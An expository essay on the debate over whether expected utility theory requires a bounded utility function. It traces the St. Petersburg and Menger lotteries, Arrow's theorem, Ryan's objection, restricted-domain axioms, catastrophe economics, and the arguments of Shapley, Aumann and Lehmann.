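# Ryan versus Arrow on whether expected utility requires bounded utility

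## Why St. Petersburg lotteries seem to require bounded utility

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, treats each option as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes, its expected utility may be infinite. Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who built the modern theory, concluded that a rational agent must therefore have a bounded utility function, one whose values all lie between two finite numbers. Terence Ryan disputed this in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1974, and Arrow replied in the same issue.

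A bounded utility function can keep increasing forever. If the utility of w dollars is w/(w + 1), every further dollar adds some utility, but no fortune reaches a utility of 1. The logarithm, which economists use far more often, is unbounded because it eventually exceeds any number, though it increases slowly.

### The game and Bernoulli's answer

In the lottery behind the dispute, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2^n dollars if the first head comes on toss n. That happens with probability 1/2^n, so each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected payoff, making it infinite. A player who cared only about expected dollars would pay any finite sum for a ticket. Yet half of all plays pay $2, and three-quarters pay $4 or less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a version of the problem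 with a die in a 1713 letter, and the mathematician Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. The name comes from the St. Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published an answer in 1738.

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of that paper, Daniel Bernoulli (1954) proposed valuing a gamble by the utility of its prizes rather than their amount. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. This function is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds no more utility than the dollar before it. For a player with no other wealth, toss n now contributes n ln 2 / 2^n to expected utility. The fractions n/2^n add up to 2, so the expected utility is 2 ln 2 = ln 4, the utility of a sure $4. (Bernoulli got two ducats because his prizes,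 which began at one ducat, were half as large.) Richer players should value the game more, but not much more. Someone who owns a hundred ducats should value it at about four, and someone who owns a thousand at about six.

Cramer proposed a simpler solution in a letter that Bernoulli quotes. Suppose that any sum above 2^24 ducats, roughly 17 million, brings no more pleasure than 2^24 does. The game is then worth 13 ducats. Cramer's utility function is bounded, and any bounded function would also give the game a finite value, because if no outcome has a utility above some number M, no probability-weighted average of utilities can exceed M. But Cramer also tried the square root of the prize, which has no bound, and got a price just under three ducats. Concavity therefore seemed to be enough, even without a bound.

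### Menger's lottery

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that concave utility is not enough to keep expected utility finite. Logarithmic utility works for the original game only because the logarithm grows so much more slowly than the prizes, and another lottery can have prizes that grow faster. Suppose the prize for a first head on toss n is e^(2^n) dollars. The first five prizes are about $7.39, $54.60, $2,981, $8.9 million and $79 trillion. The logarithm of the nth prize is 2^n and the probability of winning it is 1/2^n, so every toss again contributes exactly 1 to the expected utility, which is infinite.

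The same construction works for any utility function that is unbounded above, not only the logarithm. For each n, some prize has a utility of at least 2^n. If the lottery pays that prize with probability 1/2^n, each toss adds at least 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. A more sharply concave function only requires larger prizes. The prizes need not be money, so the argument holds even if money eventually runs out of uses. The construction fails only if utility has a ceiling, because 2^n then exceeds the ceiling after finitely many tosses. According to Menger's theorem, as stated in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (Muller and Marwala, 2019), the game has a finite price for every possible sequence of payoffs if and only if the utility function is bounded.

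### From a strange price to a contradiction

An infinite expected utility is odd. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that a player would strictly prefer the lottery to any prize it could pay, since every prize is finite. A winner of any amount would therefore trade it for a new ticket. Some philosophers accept this. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover argue that any finite price is worth paying, because the game is at least as good as a version that stops after any given number of tosses, and the values of these shortened games rise without limit. If the case for bounded utility rested on how absurd it seems to pay any finite price, it would be a clash of intuitions.

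The better case uses an axiom of expected utility theory itself. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C (a lottery that gives A with some probability p and C otherwise) is worse than B, and some other mixture is better. The idea is that no prize is so good that any chance of it, however small, makes a mixture better than B. Suppose L is a lottery with infinite expected utility. L is better than a sure $2, which is better than a sure $1, so by continuity there must be some p above zero small enough that "L with probability p, otherwise $1" is worse than the $2. But this mixture has infinite expected utility for every p above zero, even one in a trillion, so it is always better than the $2 and the mixture that continuity requires does not exist.

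The same result follows from finite numbers, without multiplying by infinity. Suppose a has utility 0, b has utility 1, and L is cut short after two million tosses, with the player receiving a if no head has appeared by then. This shortened game has an expected utility of at least two million, so a one-in-a-million chance of it, with a otherwise, has an expected utility of at least 2 and is better than b. However the coin falls, the full lottery gives a prize at least as good as the shortened one does. Anyone who accepts this must also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of L to b. The same argument works for smaller chances if L is cut off later.

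Arrow turned the conflict into a theorem. He set out his account of choice in lectures published in Helsinki in 1965, revised the first of them in *Exposition of the theory of choice under uncertainty* (1966), and later returned to the subject in *Essays in the Theory of Risk-Bearing*. As Muller and Marwala report it, his utility boundedness theorem holds that any utility function satisfying the conditions of the expected utility theorem must be bounded both above and below. The expected utility theorem assigns every action a real number equal to the expected utility of its outcomes, and the agent prefers the action with the higher number. If utility is unbounded, Menger's recipe yields an action with infinite expected utility, and since infinity is not a real number, no such number exists for that action.

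*The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky 2009) sets out the two of Arrow's assumptions that matter most here. "Ordering" means that the agent's choices among actions fit a single ranking. "Monotone continuity" applies to a sequence of ever narrower events, such as "the first head comes after toss k" for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., where no state of the world belongs to all of them. If the agent prefers b to a, they should still prefer b after someone changes the consequences of a on an event far enough along the sequence. Arrow's reason was that such an event is small "by any reasonable standards". Chichilnisky's version of the axiom allows any change on the small event, and this brings back the earlier contradiction. If we toss a second coin and replace a with a ticket for L when that coin's first head comes after toss k, the agent prefers the altered a to b, however large k is.

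One can reject the continuity axiom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that anyone who faces the St. Petersburg game has good reason to. But doing so gives up a lot, because continuity is part of what allows a single scale of real numbers to represent preferences.

Ryan and Arrow disagree over the assumption that the agent ranks *all* such lotteries, including Menger's. A utility function can be unbounded even if every prize has finite utility. The logarithm, for example, gives every sum of money above zero a finite utility but has no bound. The encyclopedia's argument that the utility function "has to be bounded" because continuity excludes prizes of infinite utility therefore fails. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, an agent whose utility equals dollars satisfies continuity and all the other standard axioms. The contradiction appears only when the agent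 must also rank Menger's lottery.

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which became the best-known foundation for expected utility theory, imply that utility is bounded, though he did not foresee this. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered it afterwards, and that Arrow found the same for a similar system. Wakker attributes the bound to the requirement that the agent rank every conceivable act. He relaxes that requirement, keeps Savage's other postulates, and recovers unbounded utility for lotteries whose expected utility is finite. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had already given axioms that do not force a bound, for a set of lotteries that all have finite expected utility. The mathematics alone therefore does not settle the matter in Arrow's favor, and he also needs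 a reason why a rational agent must have a view about Menger's lottery.

There is a fairly good case for taking the St. Petersburg lottery seriously. Every prize is finite and every probability is definite, so the agent knows exactly what is on offer. The lottery is also hard to dismiss as a fantasy on the grounds that nobody may be able to pay the prizes, a doubt that Lloyd Shapley and Robert Aumann discussed in 1977. Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that an agent who gives any probability above zero to the offer being genuine already holds a lottery with infinite expected utility.

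### Utility without a floor

Arrow's theorem also requires utility to be bounded below, by the same construction with the signs reversed. If utility is unbounded below, choose outcomes with utilities of −2^n or lower, and let the nth occur with probability 1/2^n. The expected utility is minus infinity, and any mixture that gives this lottery a positive probability is worse than every ordinary outcome. Logarithmic utility is unbounded below as well as above, because the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. For the nth outcome, the lottery can leave the player with e^(−2^n) dollars, which is less than a cent from n = 3 on.

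Gao and Powers (2017), in *Bounded, Sigmoid Utility for Insurance Applications*, apply Menger's argument to an insurance version of the game, in which the player faces losses. This creates a problem for the view that utility is concave throughout. If debts can grow without limit, an increasing concave function falls at least as fast as a straight line, so it has no lower bound. A utility function with a lower bound must therefore be convex somewhere among the large losses, where the agent would be willing to gamble.

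### Does Menger's mistake about the ticket matter?

Ole Peters has argued, first in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) and then at length in a study of Menger's paper, Peters (2011), that the whole tradition since 1934 rests on an error. Menger's actual game paid a player with wealth W the sum W·e^(2^n) − W. Menger thought it obvious that no normal person would risk a whole fortune on it. But the worst outcome, heads on the first toss, pays W(e² − 1), about 6.4 times the player's wealth. Someone who hands over everything for a ticket is certain to end up several times richer, so they take no risk and have no reason to refuse.

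Peters's second complaint is that Menger computed the expected utility of the prizes but left out the price. Bernoulli's test for a fair stake compares the expected gain in utility with the utility lost by paying. With logarithmic utility, that loss grows without limit as the price approaches the player's entire wealth, W. If we instead subtract the price from final wealth, as is now usual, an agent with logarithmic utility refuses Menger's game at any price of W·e² (about 7.4W) or more. Peters credits this second calculation to Laplace in 1814, but Bernoulli's paper already contains it, in an equation for the purchase price that subtracts the price from every possible final fortune. Under both calculations the agent refuses the game at some finite price, and Peters concludes that Menger had no mathematical grounds for rejecting unbounded utility.

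The first complaint is right about Menger's example, but it no longer applies after a small change to the prizes. An infinite sum stays infinite whatever happens to its first few terms, so the lottery can pay nothing unless the first ten tosses are all tails, and pay Menger's prizes from toss eleven on. The player then loses the stake with probability 1,023/1,024. An agent with logarithmic utility would still pay 99.99 percent of their fortune for a ticket, because losing that much lowers utility by about 9.2 units, while the expected gain is infinite. Peters proposes a milder game, with prizes of e^(2^n) dollars whatever the player's wealth, and relies on the second complaint. That complaint shows only that the agent refuses once the price reaches their whole fortune or slightly more. The agent still accepts every lower price, so this seems a weak sense of "resolving" the paradox.

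Even this refusal depends on the logarithm being minus infinity at zero wealth. Cramer's square root is zero there. Suppose a lottery pays 4^n dollars if it ends on toss n, starting from toss eleven, and nothing if it ends earlier. Each prize then has a utility of 2^n, so a player who stakes everything has an infinite expected utility, despite a 1,023-in-1,024 chance of ending up destitute. With the square root, no infinite loss counts against the gamble. With the logarithm one does, but only because zero wealth is infinitely bad, which means that the slightest chance of ruin outweighs any gain a lottery with finite expected utility could offer. Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes too.

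The argument from continuity compares a mixture of L and a with b, and doesn't involve buying a ticket. Peters quotes Arrow's 1951 summary of Menger, which ends with a player willing to pay any finite amount for a ticket. Peters is right to object to that last step for logarithmic utility, but the later theorem doesn't use it.

Peters wants to restore the logarithm because, under his assumptions about how wealth compounds, the expected change in the logarithm of wealth equals its long-run growth rate. He and Murray Gell-Mann add in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that a bound at infinity has no practical importance, because financial wealth is always finite. But every prize in Menger's lottery is also finite, so excluding the lottery would require a largest possible fortune or some other reason to leave it unranked.

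## Ryan's comment and Arrow's response in 1974

Ryan's objection to bounded utility was practical. On the first page of the comment, in a passage quoted in *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011), Ryan calls the bound "a drawback to the empirical implementation of the expected-utility criterion", because it seems to rule out many of the most convenient functions, such as logarithms and polynomials. These functions make calculations easy. With logarithmic utility, losing a tenth of one's wealth reduces utility by the same amount whether one is rich or poor. With quadratic utility, the expected utility of a portfolio depends only on the mean and variance of the wealth it produces.

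Besides Ryan's two examples, the bound rules out every utility function with constant relative risk aversion. Economists often describe attitudes to risk by relative risk aversion, −w·u″(w)/u′(w), which measures how strongly an agent with wealth w dislikes gambling with a given fraction of it. If relative risk aversion is the same number γ at every level of wealth, utility must be w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1 (apart from a change of scale). This function rises without limit as wealth grows if γ is below 1, falls without limit as wealth approaches zero if γ is above 1, and does both if γ = 1.

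Some simple functions are bounded. Besides that family, *A Note on the Representation of Bounded Utility Functions Defined on [a, ∞)*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2009, lists the negative exponential as the other form most economists have used. The negative exponential, 1 − e^(−aw), stays between 0 and 1 for non-negative wealth, but an agent with this utility is exactly as averse to a $1,000 coin toss with $10 million in the bank as with $10,000. The function w/(w + 1) is more plausible in this respect. Its relative risk aversion is 2w/(w + 1), which rises from 0 toward 2 as wealth grows. Arrow had already argued in his Helsinki lectures that any bounded function must behave somewhat like this, since relative risk aversion can't approach a limit above 1 as wealth approaches zero or a limit below 1 as wealth grows. He concluded that it should hover around 1.

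An economist who prefers the logarithm could also use it between one dollar and a trillion dollars and level it off outside that range. Data on ordinary choices would hardly distinguish this function from the full logarithm, so convenience seems a weak objection to bounded utility. The exception is a lottery whose tails reach beyond the range, because the answer may then depend on where the function levels off.

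### The finite-mean result

On the first page of his three-page response, Arrow acknowledged that Menger's result "clearly meets with a good deal of resistance". He also seems to have gone some way to accommodate it. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, credit the response with showing that an unbounded concave utility function still gives finite expected utilities if the agent considers only lotteries with finite expected payoffs. (Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, also cite the response for the view that it "seems natural" to require finite expected utilities. But they give pages 28–29, and the response runs from page 136 to 138, so the phrase is poor evidence of what Arrow argued in 1974.)

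An agent can therefore rank every lottery if its utility is bounded, but only some lotteries if it is unbounded. The finite-mean result gives one way to restrict the domain in the unbounded case.

The proof is short. Suppose that u is increasing and concave for wealth of zero and above, and that u(0) is finite. A lottery leaves the agent with wealth W, which is never negative and has a finite mean m above zero. Because u is concave, its graph never rises above a straight line that touches it at m. If that line has slope s, then for every level of wealth w

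u(w) ≤ u(m) + s(w − m).

Averaging both sides over the lottery's outcomes gives E[u(W)] ≤ u(m), which is Jensen's inequality. The last term disappears because W − m averages zero. Since wealth never falls below zero, E[u(W)] is also at least u(0), so expected utility lies between two finite numbers. The square root function, for example, has no upper bound, but with this utility function no lottery with a mean of $100 can have an expected utility above 10.

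The condition on u(0) matters because the logarithm doesn't satisfy it. The earlier lottery, which leaves the player with e^(−2^n) dollars with probability 1/2^n, has a mean of about seven cents and a best outcome of about 14 cents, but its expected logarithm is minus infinity. Peters and Gell-Mann's point that wealth is always finite doesn't rule out this lottery, because every amount in it lies between zero and 14 cents. With logarithmic utility, wealth must also never fall below some c above zero. The same proof then works with u(c) in place of u(0).

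Curved polynomials don't fit the proof either, since a straight line is the only polynomial that is increasing and concave for all non-negative wealth. The expected utility of a quadratic is finite only if the lottery has a finite variance, and higher powers require still thinner tails. So the finite-mean result, without further conditions, covers neither the logarithm nor the curved polynomials that Ryan wanted to keep. It covers the square root and other powers of wealth with exponents between 0 and 1, as well as ln(1 + w).

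Rieger and Wang state the result for all real outcomes, including unlimited losses, and in that form it is false. Let utility be u(x) = −e^(−x), which is increasing and concave, and let the agent's loss be exponentially distributed with mean 1, so that a loss of l has probability density e^(−l) and utility −e^l. The product of the two is −1 for every l, and integrating it over all losses from zero to infinity gives an expected utility of minus infinity. The expected payoff is finite, at −1, but this does not limit the probability of large losses enough to keep expected utility finite when utility falls exponentially. Expected utility would be −2 with a mean loss of 0.5 and −10 with a mean loss of 0.9, but it is minus infinity for any mean loss of 1 or more.

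In other cases a finite mean asks for too much. The St. Petersburg lottery has an infinite mean, but with square-root utility its expected utility is

Σ 2^(n/2)/2^n = Σ 2^(−n/2) = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41,

which is the utility of a sure $5.83. An agent who ranked only lotteries with finite means would have no view on the very game that Cramer and Bernoulli set out to price.

One could instead admit every lottery whose expected utility is finite for the agent. This keeps as many lotteries as possible, but the set then differs from agent to agent. For example, someone with square-root utility would rank the St. Petersburg game, but someone whose utility equals dollars would not. Requiring strict concavity does not remove the difference. Rieger and Wang point out that the strictly concave function x − e^(−x) still gives the game an infinite expected utility, because it is nearly linear for large x. For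 all agents with increasing concave utility, finite at zero, to rank the same lotteries over non-negative wealth, those lotteries must have finite means.

The result also depends on weighting each outcome by its actual probability. In cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people choose in practice, people give extra weight to small chances of extreme outcomes. Rieger and Wang prove that a lottery with a finite mean can then have infinite value, even though the value of gains is concave. (Pavlo Blavatskyy found the same independently.)

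For example, a variant of the St. Petersburg game that pays 1.9^n dollars with probability 1/2^n has a mean of $19. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of a gain x as x^0.88, and their weighting function turns a small probability p of winning the top prizes into a weight of roughly p^0.61. Far enough along, each further toss multiplies the value of the prize by about 1.76 and its weight by about 0.66, so it contributes about 15 percent more than the one before, and the total value is infinite. Five of the seven experimental studies that Rieger and Wang tabulate produced estimates with this problem. A bounded value function avoids it for every lottery. The problem doesn't count against unbounded utility as a theory of rational choice, but it weakens Ryan's empirical case, because a finite mean doesn't guarantee a finite value in the theory that later became the leading descriptive rival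 to expected utility.

### Axioms for a restricted domain

Excluding lotteries merely because their sums diverge would be unsatisfying, so later theorists looked for conditions on preferences that would explain the restriction. Fishburn's 1975 axioms apply to a convex set of lotteries (one that contains every mixture of any two of its members), and they are necessary and sufficient for expected utilities to be finite throughout the set. He returned to the subject in *Unbounded Utility Functions in Expected Utility Theory* (1976), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

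Wakker later proposed a simpler condition, truncation-continuity. Truncating a lottery from above means replacing every prize better than some cutoff prize with the cutoff prize. If an agent prefers a lottery P to a lottery Q with finitely many outcomes, truncation-continuity requires that the agent still prefer the truncated P to Q for some high enough cutoff. Similarly, if the agent prefers Q to P, the agent must still prefer Q when the prizes in P below some low enough cutoff are replaced with the cutoff prize.

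Suppose the agent with square-root utility follows expected utility for all lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but treats the St. Petersburg lottery as equal to a sure utility of 5 rather than 2.41. This is consistent with the idea that better prizes make a better lottery, since the full game is still at least as good as each truncated one. But truncation-continuity excludes it. The agent prefers the full game to a sure utility of 4, even though every truncated game is worth less than 2.42, so the preference depends entirely on prizes beyond any cutoff one could name.

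Menger's lottery violates a different condition in Wakker's theorem, that every lottery in the domain is exactly as good as some lottery with finitely many outcomes. If utility is unbounded, Menger's lottery is better than every lottery with finitely many outcomes. Truncation-continuity is needed in full for lotteries whose good and bad tails both contribute infinite amounts to expected utility, which is then infinity minus infinity. Truncating the good tail at any cutoff makes the expected utility minus infinity.

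The method of truncation makes some difference. If one cuts the St. Petersburg lottery at $8, Wakker's method moves all the remaining probability to $8, and the mean is $4. Fishburn's method discards the larger prizes and scales up the probabilities of the rest, which gives about $3.43. Bruno de Finetti's method moves the discarded probability to $0, which gives $3. According to Wakker, Fishburn's axiom is more restrictive because its truncation is more drastic, and an agent who maximizes expected utility can violate it if probabilities are only finitely additive. Roughly, this means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events need not add up to the probability that one of them happens.

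In *Expected Utility Without Bounds* (2014), David Dillenberger and Vijay Krishna pair a limit on how fast utility may grow with a limit on how much probability a lottery may put in its tails. In the simplest version, one chooses a positive function v and admits only utility functions whose absolute value never exceeds some constant times v. If the agent then ranks only lotteries for which the average of v is finite, every expected utility is finite too. For non-negative wealth w, choosing v = 1 + w gives the finite-mean restriction, while v = 1 + w² admits fewer lotteries but allows quadratic utility. Ryan could use any of the convenient utility functions this way, but each requires its own limit on the tails.

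This approach leaves some lotteries unranked. Wakker regards completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, as the most questionable condition in decision theory, and knows of no "sensible" complete ranking of options with infinite expected utility. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) also removes the bound from a theory like Savage's by giving up a complete ordering.

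Leaving some lotteries over infinitely many of Menger's prizes unranked is harder to accept because the agent can rank any lottery over finitely many of them. If Menger's lottery is one of the options, the agent still has to choose, and the theory gives no guidance.

### Heavy tails in catastrophe economics

Rieger and Wang defend the finite-mean restriction by arguing that no person or organization can offer a lottery with an unlimited expected payoff. This argument is reasonable for gambles that someone offers, such as those in a casino, but weaker for risks that nobody offers. In the economics of catastrophes, expectations can be infinite simply because we don't know how risky the world is.

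Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) contains the best-known example. In it, future consumption is e^g times today's, where g is the growth rate over the period, and relative risk aversion is a constant γ above 1. The utility of a little extra future consumption is then proportional to e^(−γg), which is enormous if consumption collapses. If g follows a normal distribution with a known variance, the average of e^(−γg) is finite. But if people must estimate the variance from limited data, averaging over its possible values gives g a Student's t-distribution under standard assumptions. The tails of this distribution shrink only as a power of g, while e^(−γg) grows exponentially as g falls, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything today to secure a little more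 consumption in the worst futures.

A restriction to finite means doesn't exclude such cases, because consumption can't fall below zero and a lottery over losses of consumption therefore always has a finite mean. The problem arises because utility has no lower bound, as it did with the logarithm. A restriction to finite expected utility would exclude these cases, but the agent then couldn't rank the policies that affect the catastrophe. A theory meant to guide those policies should be able to rank them, so Arrow's side has the stronger case here.

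In *Expected Utility and Catastrophic Consumption Risk* (2015), Masako Ikefuji and colleagues accordingly derive conditions on the utility function that keep expected utility and expected marginal utility finite even when risks have heavy tails. Arrow seems not to have changed his mind about Menger. In a 2009 note on discounting, which Peters quotes, he compared Menger with Bernoulli and wrote that "a deeper understanding was achieved only with Karl Menger's paper".

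Even when utility is bounded, the choice of bound can matter a great deal. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe that leaves only a fraction C of today's consumption, and that the probability of C falling below c is √c. Let the utility of consuming a fraction c be −1/c, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 2. Without a bound, expected utility is minus infinity, and the agent would give up any fraction of consumption short of the whole to remove the risk. If utility stops falling once consumption reaches 1 percent of today's level, expected utility is about −1.018, and the agent would give up 1.8 percent. If it stops falling only at a millionth of today's level, expected utility is about −3, and the agent would give up two-thirds. The two bounded functions assign the same utility to every outcome in which at least 1 percent of consumption survives.

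## Shapley and Aumann on the paradox in 1977

Anyone who wants to keep unbounded utility needs a reason for refusing to rank lotteries like Menger's. Lloyd Shapley, then a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, suggested that no rational person would believe such an offer. He made this argument in a 1972 RAND paper, which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 1977. That year the journal also published a reply by the game theorist Robert Aumann and a second note by Shapley.

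### The con game

Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox: A Con Game?*, defends an agent whose utility is proportional to money. Such an agent seems committed to paying any entrance fee for the St. Petersburg lottery. According to the abstract, that conclusion also requires an assumption about "the credulity of the gambler", who must believe that the other side will pay any prize, however large.

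Suppose the bank has 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and hands over all of it if the player wins more. Each of the first 40 tosses adds one dollar to the expected payoff, as before. The 1/2^40 chance that all 40 land tails, which wins the player the bank's 2^40 dollars, adds one more, for a total of $41. Doubling the bank's funds adds only a dollar, and a bank with about a million dollars (2^20) makes the game worth $21. Cramer's first solution uses the same arithmetic but limits the player's pleasure rather than the bank's funds, as Shapley does.

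The player needn't know the limit. If it is 2^K dollars, where K is an unknown whole number independent of the coin tosses, the expected payoff is the average of K, plus one. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that the limit is 2^20 dollars, and thinks it is otherwise 2^1000 dollars (a number with 302 digits), should pay about $22. So Shapley's answer still works if the player gives a small probability to an absurdly large limit. But as Hájek and Smithson observed, the expected payoff is infinite again if the player gives even a one-in-a-million probability to the bank having no limit. Shapley therefore needs this probability to be zero, which is a stronger claim than that the offer is very hard to believe.

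Zero may be defensible when the prize is money. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also said that anyone who offers the game is a liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the bank needs no funds until the coin has landed, and that a central bank could then issue a check for whatever sum the player has won. Jeffrey objected that a large enough check would cause inflation, and the encyclopedia responds that the game's designer can take inflation into account. But if the world contains a finite quantity of goods, no sum of money can be worth more than all of them, however much the central bank prints.

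Disbelief seems to explain less about how people behave. In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer asked experimental subjects how much they would pay for shortened versions of the game with different maximum prizes. Their valuations stopped rising once the largest prize exceeded about €16, a sum any experimenter can pay. Neugebauer attributes this to people neglecting outcomes with small probabilities. The result doesn't contradict Shapley, who claimed only to have found a sufficient reason for refusing the full game, but it suggests that most people would refuse to pay $41 even if they trusted the bank completely.

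The reply is also weaker if the prizes aren't money, as Aumann argued in a passage that the encyclopedia quotes. He wrote that the payoffs need not be commodities, and that the ticket might admit its holder to an open-ended activity that brings "sensations that he has not heretofore experienced". His examples were entering a monastery, climbing a mountain and doing research that might have spectacular results, and no bank balance limits prizes like these. Another example in the encyclopedia is days spent in Heaven, whose utility need not diminish as they accumulate.

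One could extend Shapley's disbelief to experiences in two ways, but neither helps much. A player might doubt that this stranger can supply an experience worth 2^n units of utility for every n. That is a reason to ignore the stranger, but the lottery remains possible and the player still has to rank it. Or the player might doubt that anything could supply such experiences. This comes close to conceding Arrow's conclusion, since it means the utilities of all possible outcomes lie below some ceiling.

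### Aumann's gamble between a prize and death

Aumann also argued directly for bounded utility, without using infinite lotteries. According to Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, he argued that if utility is unbounded, then for any chance of success, however small, some prize is so good that a gamble between that prize and death is better than a long and happy life. Aumann thought this very unreasonable.

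The derivation takes one line. Expected utility theory lets us choose the zero and the unit of the scale, so let death have utility 0 and the long life utility 1. Let λ be the chance of success. If utility has no upper bound, some prize c has a utility greater than 1/λ, and therefore

λ·u(c) + (1 − λ)·0 > 1.

Conversely, if no outcome has a utility above M and the chance of winning is 1/M or less, no prize makes the gamble better than the long life. A bound on utility therefore amounts to a minimum chance of winning, below which no prize would justify risking one's life.

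Restricting the domain of gambles does not avoid the problem, because this gamble has only two outcomes, both with finite utility. Its expected utility is therefore finite under every utility function, and any theory of risky choice ought to be able to rank it. But the result contradicts no axiom. An agent with unbounded utility can accept all such gambles and remain consistent, so Aumann's argument depends on whether that preference is reasonable.

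The same thing happens with money. Suppose the agent can keep $1 million for certain or accept a gamble that leaves them with nothing if they lose. With square-root utility, the sure million has a utility of 1,000, so a one-in-a-billion chance of winning is better only if the prize is more than $10^24, which has a utility of 10^12. With x/(x + 10^6), the sure million has a utility of one half and every prize has a utility below 1, so no prize is enough if the chance of winning is one half or less. The table gives the amount the prize must exceed at various chances, and adds a bounded function that levels off much later.

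| Chance of winning | √x | x/(x + 10^6) | x/(x + 10^12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | $2.8 million | $5 million | $1.7 million |
| 50 percent | $4 million | no prize is enough | $2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | no prize is enough | $1 billion |
| 1 in a billion | $10^24 | no prize is enough | no prize is enough |

Bounded utility doesn't require extreme caution. An agent with the utility function x/(x + 10^6) does seem far too cautious, because it turns down an even chance of any fortune, however large. But with x/(x + 10^12), the agent is nearly neutral toward risk for prizes of a few million dollars, and refuses gambles whatever the prize only when the chance of winning is about one in a million or less.

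If utility has no lower bound, the construction also works in reverse. For any small probability ε, some outcome is so bad that immediate death is better than a gamble that gives that outcome with probability ε and a long, happy life otherwise. On the same scale, the bad outcome's utility must be below −(1 − ε)/ε, or about minus a billion for a one-in-a-billion chance. Some people may find this easier to accept because certain fates seem worse than death, though perhaps not a billion times worse.

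In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) distrust intuitions like Aumann's about tiny chances of huge rewards. They cite an experiment in which one group would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as another would pay to save 20,000. If people can't feel the difference between those numbers, they probably can't imagine a prize worth a billion long and happy lives either, and they may refuse the gamble because they are picturing something much smaller.

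This is a reasonable worry, but it would be stronger if utility were a quantity of happiness that people could misjudge. In expected utility theory, an agent's utilities summarize their preferences among gambles. If someone would still refuse every gamble of this kind at odds of one in a billion after careful thought, then their utility function is bounded, and they haven't made a mistake about its value. Aumann's argument gives a good reason to think that most people's utility is bounded, but it doesn't show that everyone's must be, which is what Arrow needed. Russell and Isaacs point out that a theory of rational choice should also cover merely possible people with less modest ends, provided their preferences are rational.

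Neugebauer raises a different objection, that people always want more. They would take double an enormous fortune if offered it, if only for their children's sake. This counts against Cramer's cap, but not against bounded utility functions that keep rising.

### What if a long life is infinitely good?

Lehmann finds Aumann's argument convincing against unbounded utility but thinks it does not rule out infinite utility. The argument assumes that a long and happy life has a finite utility that a good enough prize could exceed. If the life instead has infinite utility and nothing is better, then no gamble between death and some other prize can be better than the life, even if the utilities of lesser goods, such as sums of money, increase without limit.

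To make sense of this, Lehmann uses nonstandard numbers, which include the ordinary numbers, infinite numbers larger than every ordinary number, and infinitely small numbers. He also changes when one expected utility counts as greater than another. A positive number x counts as greater than y only if it exceeds y by at least some ordinary fraction of x, so adding a finite gain to an infinite utility does not make it greater.

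This weakens two of the standard axioms, the first of which is continuity. Lehmann imagines a patient who will die within weeks unless they have an operation, which brings either a long and happy life or immediate death. Continuity requires that the patient prefer the remaining weeks if the operation's chance of success is small enough. If the long life has infinite utility and the weeks have finite utility, the operation is better at any chance above zero. Lehmann says that a patient who would choose the operation however small the chance isn't irrational, and many people would agree, since the patient has little to lose.

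But the case gets worse if we lengthen the alternative. Consider a sequence of about 4,200 happy lives, each a week longer than the one before, from one week to eighty years. If each added week made life only finitely many times better, the last life would be only finitely many times better than the first. So if eighty years are infinitely better than one week, some single week must make an infinite difference. An agent guaranteed a life one week short of that point would give it up for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the extra week, with death otherwise. This seems at least as unreasonable as the preference Aumann objected to.

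The other axiom is independence, which says that if A is better than B, then a mixture of A with some third option is better than the same mixture with B in place of A. Suppose two operations each have an even chance of giving the patient a long and happy life. If the first fails, the patient's family receives $1 million, and if the second fails, the family receives nothing. By independence, a patient who wants their family to have the money should choose the first operation. In Lehmann's theory the patient is indifferent, because a million dollars is negligible beside the infinite utility of a long and happy life. Lehmann's own example is a lottery for a week in Hawaii. A player might want the trip so much that they don't care whether losers get a free magazine.

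An agent can satisfy independence and still treat some goods as infinitely better than others. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She prefers whichever option gives her the higher chance of going to the aquarium, and considers the park only if those chances are equal. Her preferences satisfy independence, even in a version for infinitely many outcomes, but she too violates continuity. Independence therefore fails because of how Lehmann compares infinite numbers, whereas continuity fails because of infinite utility itself.

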